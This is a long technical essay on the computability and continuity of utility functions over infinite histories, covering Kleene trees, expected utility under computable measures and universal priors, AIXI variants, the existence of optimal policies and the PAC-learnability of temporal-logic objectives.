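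By the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem, even the bound adds nothing for utilities that a program computes on every computable history. The bound does matter for estimates that only rise, as Friedberg's original example shows. Stated as a utility on all computable histories, the example assigns 1 to 0000… and to any history whose first 1 comes after n ≥ 1 zeros, where K(n) < log₂(n) − 1. It assigns 0 to all other histories.

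Given a generator of L bits, the utility program starts with the estimate 0 and reads 2^(L+c+1) + 1 symbols. If they are all zeros, it raises the estimate to 1. This is correct because either the history is 0000…, or its first 1 comes after n zeros, where K(n) ≤ L + c < log₂(n) − 1. If the program finds a 1 after n zeros, it runs all programs shorter than log₂(n) − 1 bits in parallel and raises the estimate to 1 if any of them prints n. For every computable history, the estimates never fall, and they converge to the history's utility.

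Rising estimates guarantee lower semicontinuity when the program is given a history tape, but not here. The utility is 1 at 0000… and 0 at the histories that had utility 1 in the previous example, and those histories come arbitrarily close to 0000….

Hoyrup and Rojas also construct a more extreme case. For a suitable constant b, let the utility be 1 if, for every n, some program shorter than n/2 + b bits prints a sequence that begins with the first n symbols of the history, and 0 otherwise. Given source code of length L for the history, a program needs to check only finitely many n, because the source code itself is short enough for all larger n. It can therefore produce rising estimates of the utility. But every finite string has computable continuations that violate the condition, so the utility is not lower semicontinuous at any history where it equals 1.

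Rauzy connects these results to Borel's 1912 suggestion that the size of a number's definition might help us recognise the number when approximations alone can't. Hoyrup and Rojas show that knowing this size can help a program confirm some properties, but doesn't let it compute a discontinuous function on all the computable reals.

### Computable histories and uniform depth

Even where the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield theorem guarantees continuity, it doesn't guarantee a single reading depth for all sequences. The standard counterexample is the Kleene tree, which Stephen Kleene constructed and presented in a 1953 lecture, according to *Church's thesis and related axioms in Coq's type theory* (2020). It is an infinite tree of binary strings that has no computable infinite path, even though a program can decide whether any given string belongs to it.

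To build one, we number all programs that take a number as input, starting from 0. A string of length n belongs to the tree unless, for some i < n, program i on input i prints the string's symbol at position i within n steps. A program can check this by running the first n programs for at most n steps each, and every initial part of a string in the tree is also in the tree.

The tree has an infinite path. One such path has 1 at position i if program i prints 0 on input i, and 0 otherwise. Its symbol at position i always differs from what program i prints on input i, so every initial part of the path is in the tree. But no infinite path is computable. If program j printed a path's symbol at position i for every input i, then on input j it would print the symbol at position j, and the path would leave the tree once program j had run for enough steps to print that symbol.

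Now let the utility of a history be the length of its shortest initial part outside the tree. Every computable history leaves the tree eventually, so a program that reads symbols until this happens halts on every computable history and prints its exact utility. The utility is also unbounded. For every n, the tree contains a string of length n, and continuing this string with zeros gives a computable history with utility above n.

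If the program reads one more symbol after the history leaves the tree and prints that symbol, the utility is between 0 and 1 but has no uniform reading depth. For any n, we can take a string of length n in the tree and add zeros until it leaves the tree. Two computable histories can both start with this longer string and differ in the next symbol, so one has utility 0 and the other has utility 1.

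Neither example contradicts the earlier theorem for finite alphabets. Both programs run forever on the uncomputable paths through the tree, so the search for a reading depth would never end.

A program with a halting oracle could generate the uncomputable path described above. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023) includes a general result of this kind, for computable binary trees, as an exercise.

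Functions on the computable reals can also be continuous without being uniformly continuous, and *Demuth's path to randomness* (2014) describes how to construct examples that are computable from source code. *Constructive Reverse Mathematics* (2018) proves, without the usual classical principles, that a Kleene tree exists exactly when some function of a certain well-behaved kind on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous but not uniformly continuous. By contrast, *More conservativity for weak Kőnig's lemma* (2024) notes that the claim that every continuous function on this interval is bounded is equivalent to König's lemma for binary trees, over a weak base theory that deals mainly in computable objects.

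A Kleene tree also gives a utility that is computable on all histories but reaches its maximum only on uncomputable ones. Let the utility be 1 − 2^(−n) if the history first leaves the tree at length n, and 1 if it never leaves. A program can compute this to within any e > 0, because it can print 1 and stop if the history is still in the tree at a length n where 2^(−n) is below e. Every computable history eventually leaves the tree, so its utility is below 1.

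### Writing the history in another notation

Suppose we add a new symbol to the front of each button history, 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. A program can then compute the button utility by reading only that symbol and printing it. In this notation the utility is computable and uniformly continuous, with a reading depth of 1.

The agent behaves as before, but the new notation changes which histories are close together. Here are the distances from the history in which the agent never presses to histories in which it presses once, at various positions.

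| Original history | Distance from 0000… | New notation | Distance from 0000… in new notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000000000… | 1 | 11000000000… | 1 |
| 0100000000… | 1/2 | 10100000000… | 1 |
| 0010000000… | 1/4 | 10010000000… | 1 |
| 0000000001… | 1/512 | 10000000001… | 1 |

As the press comes later, the histories in the new notation approach 1000…, which would mean that the agent presses the button but not at any step. No actual history has this description. The set of valid descriptions therefore isn't compact, because it is missing the limit 1000…, much as the set of binary histories without 0000… is missing 0000….

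The same trick works for every utility function U between 0 and 1, however discontinuous. We describe each history h by a sequence with the binary digits of U(h) at the even positions and the symbols of h at the odd positions. A program can approximate the utility by copying enough of those binary digits. If we could choose the notation to suit the utility, every such utility would be computable and continuous, so these terms are meaningful only once we have fixed the notation.

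Many changes of notation don't affect whether a utility is computable or continuous, because programs can translate between the old and new notations in both directions. For example, if an agent has 40 possible action-observation pairs, we can write each pair as six bits, and a program can translate either way as it reads. With the extra button symbol, programs can translate in only one direction. A program can recover the original history by deleting the first symbol, but to add that symbol it would have to compute the button utility.

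Bauer (2023), in *Spreen spaces and the synthetic Kreisel-Lacombe-Shoenfield-Tseitin theorem*, uses a similar distinction in constructive mathematics. He considers the set of binary sequences that either are 0000… or contain a 1. Classically, every binary sequence belongs to this set, but a constructive proof that a sequence belongs to it must establish which of the two cases holds. This is the information in the extra symbol.

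Giving the program source code also changes which histories count as close. Hoyrup and Rojas discuss the Ershov topology, which is generated by the properties that a program can confirm from source code. On Friedberg's restricted set of histories, a program can confirm that a history is 0000…, so 0000… is isolated in this topology. The button utility on that set is therefore continuous in the Ershov topology but not in the product topology. If we instead allow, for every n, the history with n zeros, then a 1, then zeros forever, Hoyrup and Rojas show that 0000… is no longer isolated. Any property that a program can confirm for 0000… also holds for infinitely many other histories, including all those where K(n) is small enough compared with n.

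The product topology corresponds to a notation in which each symbol records one step, in order, so an observer can write the history as it happens. They can't do this with the extra button symbol. If the agent hasn't pressed the button after a thousand days, the right first symbol still depends on what it does later. If the observer writes 0, a later press makes the record false. If they write 1 and the agent never presses the button, they have written 1000…, which describes no history. They can safely write 1 once the agent has pressed the button, but they can't safely write 0 on any day. Redescribing outcomes in this way, as people sometimes propose in debates over whether an agent's preferences must be computable, puts the uncomputable part of the problem into the input.

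## Computing expected utility with and without continuity

An agent rarely knows which history will follow from its choices, so it ranks its options by expected utility, the average of U under its probability distribution over histories. An average can be easier to compute than the values that go into it, so a program may be able to compute the expected value of U even when no program can compute U itself.

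A distribution over histories is a computable measure if a program can approximate the probability of every cylinder, that is, the chance that the history begins with a given string. For an agent, the environment determines the probability of each observation after each possible past, and the policy determines the probability of each action. The probability of a string is the product of these probabilities along it, so the measure is computable if programs can compute both the environment's and the policy's probabilities.

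### Summing over finitely many strings

Suppose the alphabet is finite, U is computable with values between 0 and 1, and P is a computable measure. A program can then approximate the expected utility to within e in three steps.

1. Search for the reading depth N of the program for U with allowed error e/2. For each string x of length N, the search also gives the program's output q(x), which is within e/2 of the utility of every history that begins with x. If q(x) is below 0 or above 1, replace it by 0 or 1.
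2. Count the strings of length N, and call the number M. For each string x, compute a rational number p(x) within e/(2M) of P(x).
3. Add up p(x) × q(x) over all M strings and print the sum.

Using q(x) in place of the true utilities changes the average by less than e/2. Using p(x) in place of P(x) changes each of the M terms by at most e/(2M), which adds at most e/2, so the total error is less than e.

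If a history's utility is the number whose binary expansion is that history, and each symbol is independently 1 with probability 2/3, then the true expected utility is 2/3. The earlier two-symbol table has outputs 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 for the strings 00, 01, 10 and 11, which have probabilities 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, giving an expected utility of 5/8. The error is 1/24, which is within the table's error bound of 1/8. With a six-symbol table, the error falls to 1/384.

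Computing this sum is as impractical for a realistic agent as searching for the reading depth. Random sampling takes far less computation. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, averaging the utilities of 18,445 randomly generated histories is enough to estimate the expected utility to within 0.01 with probability at least 95%. The number of histories doesn't depend on the alphabet or the reading depth.

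Continuity alone is not enough for the algorithm to work. If each symbol is a fair coin flip, the continuous utility with weights from the halting problem has expected value c/2, which no program can compute.

The algorithm takes the measure as an input and looks up cylinder probabilities as it needs them, so the same program works for every measure. Only computable utilities have such a program. Suppose the measure gives probability 1 to a single history h. Each cylinder then has probability 1 if h begins with its string and 0 otherwise, so a program that can read h can compute these probabilities. The expected utility is U(h). A program that computed expected utility for every measure would therefore compute U, so U would have to be continuous. If U is discontinuous, a program can at best work for some measures.

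### A button with known odds

Suppose an agent assigns probability (1/4) × 2^(−n) to first pressing the button on day n, for n = 0, 1, 2, …, and probability 1/2 to never pressing it. The expected button utility is the probability that the agent ever presses the button, which is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2.

If k days pass without a press, the remaining chance of a press was originally 2^(−k−1), against 1/2 for never. The updated chance of ever pressing is therefore

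2^(−k−1) / (2^(−k−1) + 1/2) = 1/(1 + 2^k).

With Demski's payoffs of 10 for pressing and −10 for never pressing, the expected utility falls as follows.

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.78 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

A program can compute every entry, but no program can compute the utility. Demski relies on such a case in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He argues that the agent doesn't need to work out whether it will ever press the button, because it only needs a probability, which it can update each day. He adds that such an agent would press immediately, since pressing gives 10 for certain and waiting gives less in expectation.

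The calculation works because we know the probability that the first press comes after day n, which is 2^(−n−2). Days 0 to 5 contribute 63/128, and the remaining days can add at most 1/128.

For any computable measure, the chance of ever pressing is computable exactly when a program can find, for each e > 0, a day after which the chance of a first press is below e. Given such a day, the program can approximate the chance of ever pressing to within e by adding up the chances of a first press on each day until then. Conversely, if a program can approximate the chance of ever pressing, it can find such a day by adding up these daily chances until the sum is within e of the total.

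### A button controlled by a random program

In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy replies with a distribution for which no program can find that day. At the start, we choose a program at random by flipping a fair coin for each of its bits. The programming language is prefix-free: no valid program is the beginning of a longer one, so the bits themselves determine where the program ends. The agent presses the button on day n if the program halts after n steps.

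This measure is computable. In n steps the machine can read at most n bits of the program, so we can run each of the 2^n strings of n bits for n steps and count how many halt at exactly step n. The count divided by 2^n is the probability of a press on day n. Kosoy notes that generating random histories from this distribution is fast. We flip a coin whenever the machine reads another bit, and run the machine for one step per day.

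The chance that the agent ever presses the button is the chance that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, usually written Ω, and no program can compute it, for the same reason that no program can compute the constant c.

Watching the button go unpressed doesn't make the chance of a later press computable either. Let S be the chance of a press in the first k days, which we can compute exactly. If no press occurs in those days, the chance of a later one is (Ω − S)/(1 − S), and anyone who could compute this could compute Ω.

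The two distributions differ in how quickly the chance of a late press shrinks. In the first, the chance of a press after day 5 is below 1%, and it halves with each further day. In the second, if the chance of a press after day D is below 2^(−n), then every program of n bits or fewer that ever halts has done so by day D, because a later halt would contribute at least 2^(−n) to that chance. Computing such a D for every n would solve the halting problem, so D must grow faster than any computable function of n.

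The button utility with a delay penalty, defined earlier, avoids this difficulty. Days 7 and later contribute at most 1/128 to its expected value, whatever the distribution of press dates, so a program can get an error below 0.01 by simulating the random machine for only the first seven days.

Kosoy asks how often an uncomputable utility has computable conditional expectations in all the cases an agent cares about. For the button, their computability depends on whether the agent's beliefs put a computable limit on how long it might still procrastinate. Beliefs that allow for every possible program, such as the universal priors below, set no such limit.

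### Programs that halt with probability 1

A program for U may fail to halt only on a set of histories with probability 0. If U is also bounded, its expected value is still computable, even if U is discontinuous.

Suppose that U has values between 0 and 1, that P is a computable measure, and that a program, given a history and an allowed error, halts with probability 1 and prints a number within that error of U. To compute the expected utility within e, we run the program with allowed error e/2 on longer and longer strings, until we can confirm that the strings on which it has halted have a total probability above 1 − e/4. This happens eventually, because the probability that the program halts within n symbols converges to 1 as n grows. We then add up the outputs, weighted by their probabilities, and count the unfinished strings as 0. The outputs contribute an error of at most e/2 and the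 unfinished strings less than e/4, which leaves e/4 for approximating the probabilities.

For example, the utility that depends on whether the first 1 is at an even or odd position is discontinuous at 0000…, but that history has probability 0 if the symbols are fair coin flips. The expected utility is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. After ten symbols, the program has halted with probability 1023/1024, and the terms up to that point add up to about 0.6660.

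The program may also print wrong answers, as long as the probability of a wrong answer is 0. With fair coin flips, a history contains infinitely many 1s with probability 1, so a program for the utility that is 1 on such histories can print 1 without reading any input. Similarly, a program for the long-run average can print 1/2. Both utilities are discontinuous at every history, but their expected values under this measure, 1 and 1/2, are trivial to compute.

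Demski's kind of distribution doesn't meet the condition. Since 0000… has probability 1/2, the program would have to halt on it after some m symbols and print a number near 0. But there is a positive probability that the first press comes later, which would make that number wrong. We can still compute the expected utility because we can make this probability as small as we like. For example, a program that reads the first seven days and prints 0 if it sees no press is wrong with probability 1/256. In general, we can compute the expected utility of a bounded utility function if, for every d > 0, we can write a program that always halts and is accurate except with probability d.

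If utility is unbounded, expected utility can be infinite even when a program computes the exact utility with probability 1. For example, the St. Petersburg game pays 2^n for n tails before the first heads, so its expected payoff is the infinite sum 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …, which diverges.

### Universal priors and unbounded utilities

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has no fixed measure to start from. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, it treats all computable environments as hypotheses and gives simpler ones, meaning those with shorter programs, exponentially more prior probability. This weighting, called a universal prior, comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in and follows the policy with the highest expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses, but no program can implement AIXI.

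Under a prior this broad, the expected value of an unbounded utility function can diverge. Suppose the symbols are numbers and the utility is the first number the agent perceives. This utility function is computable and unbounded. A program of about 2·log₂(k) + c bits, for some constant c, can print 2^k. The environment that shows this number first therefore has prior probability of at least about 2^(−c)/k², and it contributes at least about 2^k/(2^c·k²) to the expected utility. With c = 50 and k = 100, this contribution is about 10^11, and it grows without limit as k increases.

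De Blanc proves a much more general result, which doesn't require U to be computable. He assumes that the agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and that a program can compute a positive lower bound on this probability from the environment's source code. He calls U "computably unbounded from above" if a program can find finite strings that guarantee utilities above any given number. (The program may fail to halt on other strings.) If this holds for the histories still possible, then the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or +∞. If U is also computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case the agent has no basis for choosing, because policies with expected utility +∞ all tie.

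For slowly growing utilities, the number 2^k might not be large enough to outweigh the small probability of seeing it. So de Blanc uses the largest numbers that short programs can print, which grow faster than any computable function. For each such number, he constructs an environment that fits everything the agent has seen and then delivers a string that guarantees at least that much utility. The probabilities of these environments shrink only at a computable rate, so infinitely many of them contribute at least 1 each. The environments ignore the agent's actions, so the theorem covers every policy. Observations help only if they bound the utility. For example, if the utility is the first perception, the problem disappears once the agent has seen it.

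This is consistent with the earlier result that every computable utility over a finite alphabet is bounded, because de Blanc allows the set of possible perceptions to be any set of natural numbers, including an infinite one. With infinitely many possible perceptions, a computable utility can be unbounded. De Blanc calls U computable if programs can produce lower and upper bounds from longer and longer initial parts of the history, and both bounds converge to U, which agrees with the definition used so far.

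Over a finite alphabet, his theorem applies only to uncomputable utilities, such as the St. Petersburg payoff. A string of n tails followed by heads guarantees a payoff of 2^n, so the utility is computably unbounded from above, even though no program can approximate it on every history.

His earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), studies the simpler problem of choosing an untried input to an unknown function. It concludes that a computable utility has convergent expected values exactly when it is bounded. Every computable utility on histories over a finite alphabet is bounded.

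De Blanc lists several ways to avoid this problem. The simplest is to use a bounded utility. The agent could also consider fewer environments, or care about something other than its own perceptions. He calls the assumption that it cares only about perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, since it is like caring about one's perception of one's family instead of the family itself. He also lists an uncomputable utility, the length of the shortest program that prints the perception sequence. This utility is unbounded, but he says every policy has finite expected utility.

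That is true for computable policies under his example prior, which gives the ith program a weight of 2^(−i), because specifying the ith program takes only about log₂(i) bits. It is false under a prior that weights each environment by 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest program in a prefix-free language. One counterexample uses a sequence of environments in which the nth encodes the number n in its perceptions. Up to constants, the nth environment has weight 2^(−K(n)) and utility K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for n. Since K(n) is at most about log₂(n) + 2·log₂(log₂(n)), each product K(n) × 2^(−K(n)) is at least a positive constant times 1/(n·log₂(n)), and the sum of those terms over all n is infinite.

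### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Bounded utilities avoid this divergence, but AIXI has another problem. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can identify these programs, so a universal prior can't leave them out.

*Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes how such a prior arises. We feed random bits to a machine that writes its output one symbol at a time and never erases, and let ν(x) be the probability that the output begins with x. If the machine may stop after x, ν(x0) and ν(x1) can add up to less than ν(x). A function like this is called a semimeasure. A program can approximate ν(x) from below by trying more and more input bits, but, as with Kosoy's button, it can't in general compute how much probability remains to be added. A universal machine gives a weighted mixture of all the semimeasures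 that programs can approximate from below.

To calculate an expected utility, we have to decide what the missing probability means. Many researchers treat it as the chance that the agent dies, which requires a utility for each finite history. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument for this reading, and propose that the missing probability may represent ignorance instead. On their reading, if a hypothesis predicts x and then nothing, the agent treats every continuation of x as possible but assigns them no probabilities.

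The expected utility then depends on how we distribute the missing probability among the continuations. The Choquet integral, a standard tool for imprecise probabilities, gives the lowest value that any distribution would produce. For a utility between 0 and 1, it is

∫₀¹ ν(U ≥ b) db,

where ν(U ≥ b) includes the missing probability at x only if every continuation of x has utility at least b.

In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, a semimeasure predicts fair coin flips with probability 1/2 and otherwise predicts nothing. If the utility U is the number whose binary expansion is the history, the coin flips contribute 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The Choquet integral assigns the missing half to the worst history, 0000…, which contributes 0, so the Choquet value is 1/4. The opposite utility, 1 − U, also has the value 1/4, because its worst history is 1111…. With ordinary expectations, the two values would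 add up to 1.

Whether stopping is treated as death or ignorance can change which policy is better. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions, 1 and 2. The reward equals the number of the action, but each time the agent chooses 2, the environment stops with probability 1/2 before giving the reward. The reward at step t, counting from 1, has weight 2^(−t). An agent that always chooses 1 gets a total of 1. If stopping means death, an agent that always chooses 2 gets an expected total of 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so always choosing 1 is better.

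Under the Choquet integral, the agent assumes that after the environment stops it will get the lowest possible reward forever. In this environment that reward is 1, which adds 2/3, so always choosing 2 has value 4/3 and becomes the better policy. If 0 is also a possible reward, the worst continuation adds nothing and the value returns to 2/3. This agrees with Wyeth and Hutter's theorem that, when rewards are nonnegative and can be 0, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals the standard "recursive" value function, which counts the rewards received before the environment stops. They note that the most general utilities have no such Choquet form when stopping is interpreted as death.

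Wyeth and Hutter use these tools to define a version of AIXI that maximizes any continuous utility function, including one with no reward signal. Continuity ensures that an optimal policy exists. They also prove that if U is nonnegative, continuous and lower semicomputable, and the semimeasure over histories is lower semicomputable, then the Choquet value of a policy is lower semicomputable, and so is the value of the best policy. The theorem assumes continuity separately because, as they note, lower semicomputability guarantees only lower semicontinuity.

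The estimates of a Choquet value never fall, because the program starts with the worst case. When it finds more probability on a longer string, it moves that probability from the worst continuation of a shorter string to the worst continuation of the longer one, which can't be worse. For the value of a single policy, this argument needs only lower semicontinuity. The button utility therefore also has a lower semicomputable Choquet value. Each estimate is the probability of a press that the program has found so far, and with Kosoy's random program the estimates rise towards Ω.

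If stopping means death and some rewards are negative, a finite history may be worth more than its continuations, so the estimates can fall when we discover that the environment continues. With rewards of 0 and −1, for example, the value is upper semicomputable but typically not lower semicomputable. Wyeth and Hutter count the better computability of the Choquet integral in favour of the ignorance reading, though they concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

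So under a universal prior, we can generally compute only rising estimates of even a discounted utility's expected value, with no bound on their error. Updating on an observed string x adds another difficulty, because the agent must divide the probability of each string that extends x by ν(x). Both numbers have rising estimates, but the resulting estimates of their quotient can rise or fall. The divisor doesn't affect which policy is best, so Wyeth and Hutter skip the division and have the agent maximize the undivided value over the histories that begin with x.

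Rising estimates also don't resolve ties between actions, and Leike and Hutter show that because of such ties AIXI isn't even limit computable. A program can still converge to an action whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, but Leike and Hutter need the recursive value function for this result. Hutter's original "iterative" definition effectively conditions on the environment continuing forever, and with discounting over an infinite future it makes even approximately optimal actions impossible to compute in the limit. Leike and Hutter's method requires only that the values be limit computable, so Wyeth and Hutter's rising estimates don't directly improve on it.

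## When a best policy exists and can be learned

For some utility functions, every policy has another with higher expected utility, so no policy is best. A best policy does exist if the utility function is continuous and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. Continuity also lets an agent learn a nearly best policy in an environment whose probabilities it doesn't know.

### Why a continuous utility has a best policy

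A deterministic policy assigns an action to every finite sequence of observations. Suppose there are two actions and two possible observations at each step. The policy specifies one action before the first observation, one for each of the two possible first observations, and one for each of the four possible pairs. These seven decisions allow 2^7 = 128 ways to act over the first three steps. Over ten steps there are 1,023 decisions and about 9 × 10^307 ways to act, which is still a finite number.

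Deterministic policies can differ in only finitely many ways up to any given step, so the space of these policies is compact, for the same reason as the space of histories. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves this using a distance of exp(−T) between two policies, where T is the first step at which they choose differently after some history. If policies can randomize, each decision is a probability distribution over the actions. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves compactness in that case using Tychonoff's theorem, by which any product of compact spaces is compact in the product topology.

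Expected utility is continuous on this space. Given e > 0, let H be a horizon for U with error e. Two policies that make the same decisions for the first H steps give every string of H symbols the same probability. The utility varies by at most e within each cylinder, so the two expected utilities differ by at most e. A continuous function on a compact space attains its highest value, so some policy is best. The argument doesn't require the environment or the utility to be computable. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument to show that their version of AIXI has an optimal policy for every continuous utility.

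There may still be no program that follows a best policy. For example, when the agent chooses every symbol itself, only uncomputable histories maximize the earlier Kleene-tree utility, which is 1 − 2^(−n) for a history that leaves the tree at length n. But a program can get as close to the maximum as we like. It can search for a string of six symbols in the tree and start with that, which guarantees a utility of at least 1 − 2^(−7), or about 0.992.

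A continuous utility function may also have no best policy if the agent has infinitely many actions. For example, if the agent can name any whole number k and receive utility 1 − 2^(−k), the utility is continuous because it depends only on the first symbol. But no choice is best, because k + 1 always gives higher utility than k.

### A button that is always worth pressing later

With only two actions, a best policy can fail to exist only if the utility function is discontinuous. For example, no policy is best if pressing a button for the first time on day n is worth 1 − 2^(−n−1) and never pressing it is worth 0.

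| First press | Utility | Gain from waiting one more day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Day 1 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Day 2 | 0.875 | 0.0625 |
| Day 9 | 0.99902 | 0.00049 |
| Never | 0 | – |

The utilities approach 1, but no policy reaches 1. Randomizing over the days doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1. As n grows, the policy of pressing on day n converges to the policy of never pressing, which has the lowest utility.

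An agent that reasons one day at a time can fall into this trap. On each day, pressing gives a fixed utility below 1, while waiting leaves open utilities as close to 1 as we like. If the agent always chooses the action that leaves the higher utility possible, it waits forever and gets 0. It would do better to accept any utility within 0.01 of 1. Pressing on day 6, for example, gives about 0.992.

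Whether a best policy exists depends on the value of never pressing. If that value is 1, the utility function is continuous and never pressing is best. If it is 2, the function is discontinuous, but never pressing is still best. If it is below 1, no policy is best.

### Upper semicontinuity is enough

The example suggests that a jump does no harm if the utility at the limit is higher than the utilities nearby. A utility function with only jumps of this kind is upper semicontinuous, which is enough for a best policy to exist.

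To prove it, let U_n(h) be the highest utility still possible after the first n symbols of h. U_n depends only on those n symbols, so its expected value is continuous in the policy, and some policy p_n maximizes it. Let v be the least upper bound of the expected value of U over all policies. Since U_n is never below U, the expected value of U_n under p_n is at least v.

By compactness, there is a policy p such that, for every depth, infinitely many of the p_n agree with p to that depth. For any m and any n ≥ m, U_m is at least as high as U_n, so p_n also has expected U_m of at least v. By continuity, p has expected U_m of at least v for every m. If U is upper semicontinuous, then as m grows, U_m(h) falls towards U(h) for every h, and the expected value of U_m under p falls towards that of U. So p has expected utility of at least v, and no policy does better.

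The general fact behind this is a version of Weierstrass's theorem, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* states for upper semicontinuous functions on any nonempty compact space. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) gives a version for discounted rewards that allows infinitely many actions if each state's action set is compact. If the rewards are bounded and upper semicontinuous, and the transitions and action sets meet similar conditions, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The book cites Maitra's 1968 work on this kind of problem.

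The delayed button's utility function is not upper semicontinuous at 0000…, where the utility is 0 but some arbitrarily close histories have utility near 1. The utility function that rewards never committing a forbidden act is upper semicontinuous. So in every environment, some policy minimizes the chance of ever committing the act.

A best policy can exist even when the utility is not upper semicontinuous. The plain button utility is not, but an agent that can press the button at will does best by pressing it, and the day doesn't matter. If the environment involves chance, however, there may be no best policy for such a utility. Suppose the agent gets one attempt to light a lamp, an attempt on day n succeeds with probability 1 − 2^(−n−1), and the utility is 1 if the lamp ever lights and 0 otherwise. The expected utilities are then those in the table, and no policy is best.

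Wyeth and Hutter remark that optimal policies are commonly undefined for tail events, which no finite initial part of the history can affect. They cite their version of the delayed button, worth 1 − 1/t at step t, but that isn't really a tail event, since the day of the press settles the utility. The lamp does support their remark if it stays lit forever once lit and the utility is 1 when it is lit on infinitely many days. This is a tail event, and its probabilities are the same as before.

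Some tail events do have best policies. For example, an agent that writes the symbols itself can get infinitely many 1s by writing 1 every day. But we can't prove this from continuity or upper semicontinuity, because the utility has neither property when some histories satisfy the tail event and others don't. In that case, every history that fails the event has histories that satisfy it arbitrarily close by, so the utility jumps upward there.

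### Learning a nearly best policy

Even when a best policy exists, the agent may not know enough about its environment to find it. Yang and colleagues study an agent in a Markov decision process, an environment with finitely many states in which the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. The agent knows the states and actions but not the probabilities. It collects samples by acting, can reset to the starting state at any time, and then outputs a policy.

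The policy must have expected utility within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ the user picks. Researchers call such a policy "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The objective is PAC-learnable if the number of samples needed has a bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, so that the same bound works for all transition probabilities. Many definitions also require the bound to be polynomial, but Yang and colleagues only require it to be finite.

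Their first theorem says that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. The proof turns it into a problem that ends after H steps:

1. Choose a horizon H for an error of ε/3.
2. Give each string of H symbols a score, the utility of one history that begins with it. Any continuation will do, such as one state-action pair repeated forever.
3. Build a larger environment whose states are the strings of up to H symbols. The reward is 0 until step H, and then it is the score.
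4. Run ORLC, an existing algorithm with a PAC guarantee for rewards over a fixed number of steps, with a margin of ε/3.

The scores can overstate the value of the learned policy by ε/3 and understate the value of the best one by ε/3. With the algorithm's own margin, the total loss is at most ε. (Yang and colleagues use ε/2 in both places, which only guarantees a loss of at most 3ε/2.)

The larger environment grows quickly with H. With two states and two actions, each step has four possible symbols, so there are about 1.4 million strings of length at most H for H = 10 and 4 × 10^26 for H = 44.

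The first theorem assumes that the agent can look up the exact utility of any history. The second drops that assumption and shows that if the objective is computable, a program can do the learning within a bounded number of computation steps. This program finds H using the earlier search for a reading depth and gets the scores by running the utility program on finite strings.

Yang and colleagues define objectives over labels such as "fire" and "goal" instead of states and actions, so that one objective can be used in many environments. Each environment has its own function that assigns the labels. Since an environment has finitely many states and actions, only finitely many labels occur in it. So even the discounted sum of arbitrary rational rewards, which has no single horizon in general, is uniformly continuous in each environment.

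### Three objectives, and one the theorems miss

Yang and colleagues apply their second theorem to three objectives from earlier work whose learnability was unknown. One is the discounted reward from a simple reward machine. In their grid-world example, the automaton gives a reward of 1 and changes state when the agent reaches the goal without being in the fire. If every reward is between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards from step H on contribute at most 0.9^H/0.1, so 66 steps determine the sum to within 0.01. (The paper's formula for this horizon rounds the logarithm of the discount factor up to a whole number. For factors between 1/2 and 1 that number is 0, and the formula divides by it.)

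Bozkurt and colleagues define another objective by replacing a temporal-logic formula with discounted rewards. They translate the formula into an automaton with "accepting" states, which a history must visit infinitely often to satisfy the formula. Each visit to an accepting state earns 1 − γ₁ and multiplies later rewards by γ₁. At all other steps the reward is 0 and the multiplier is γ₂. As the two factors approach 1 in a suitable way, the best policy becomes one that maximizes the chance of satisfying the formula. For any fixed factors below 1, the objective is computable and therefore learnable.

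The third is geometric linear temporal logic, in which "eventually" and "always" expire at random times. It is uniformly continuous because of the reading depth worked out earlier, and a program can approximate its value by trying every combination of expiry times up to that depth.

Continuity and computability are sufficient for learning, but they aren't necessary. To prove this, Yang and colleagues give utility 0 to the single history

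abaabaaab…

in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and utility 1 to every other history. This is discontinuous, because other histories come arbitrarily close to that one. They say that every policy is optimal, since no finite environment can produce this pattern with positive probability. That isn't quite right: a policy that remembers the whole past could count the a's and produce the pattern deliberately. But the objective is still learnable. A policy that always takes the same action has no way to count, so it has expected utility 1 in every environment, and the learner can output it without taking any samples.

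A constant utility c, where c is an uncomputable number, is a simpler example that concerns only computability, since every policy is optimal. Yang and colleagues know of no objective in the literature that resembles their counterexample, and they conjecture that their conditions cover most or all of the learnable ones.

### Why "eventually" can't be learned

In linear temporal logic, operators have no time limit, so "eventually reach the goal" is satisfied by reaching it at any time. The utility is 1 if the history satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved that such a formula is PAC-learnable exactly when the first n steps, for some fixed n, always determine whether it is true. For a utility with only the values 0 and 1, over a finite alphabet, this condition is equivalent to continuity,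 so the learnable objectives in linear temporal logic are exactly the continuous ones.

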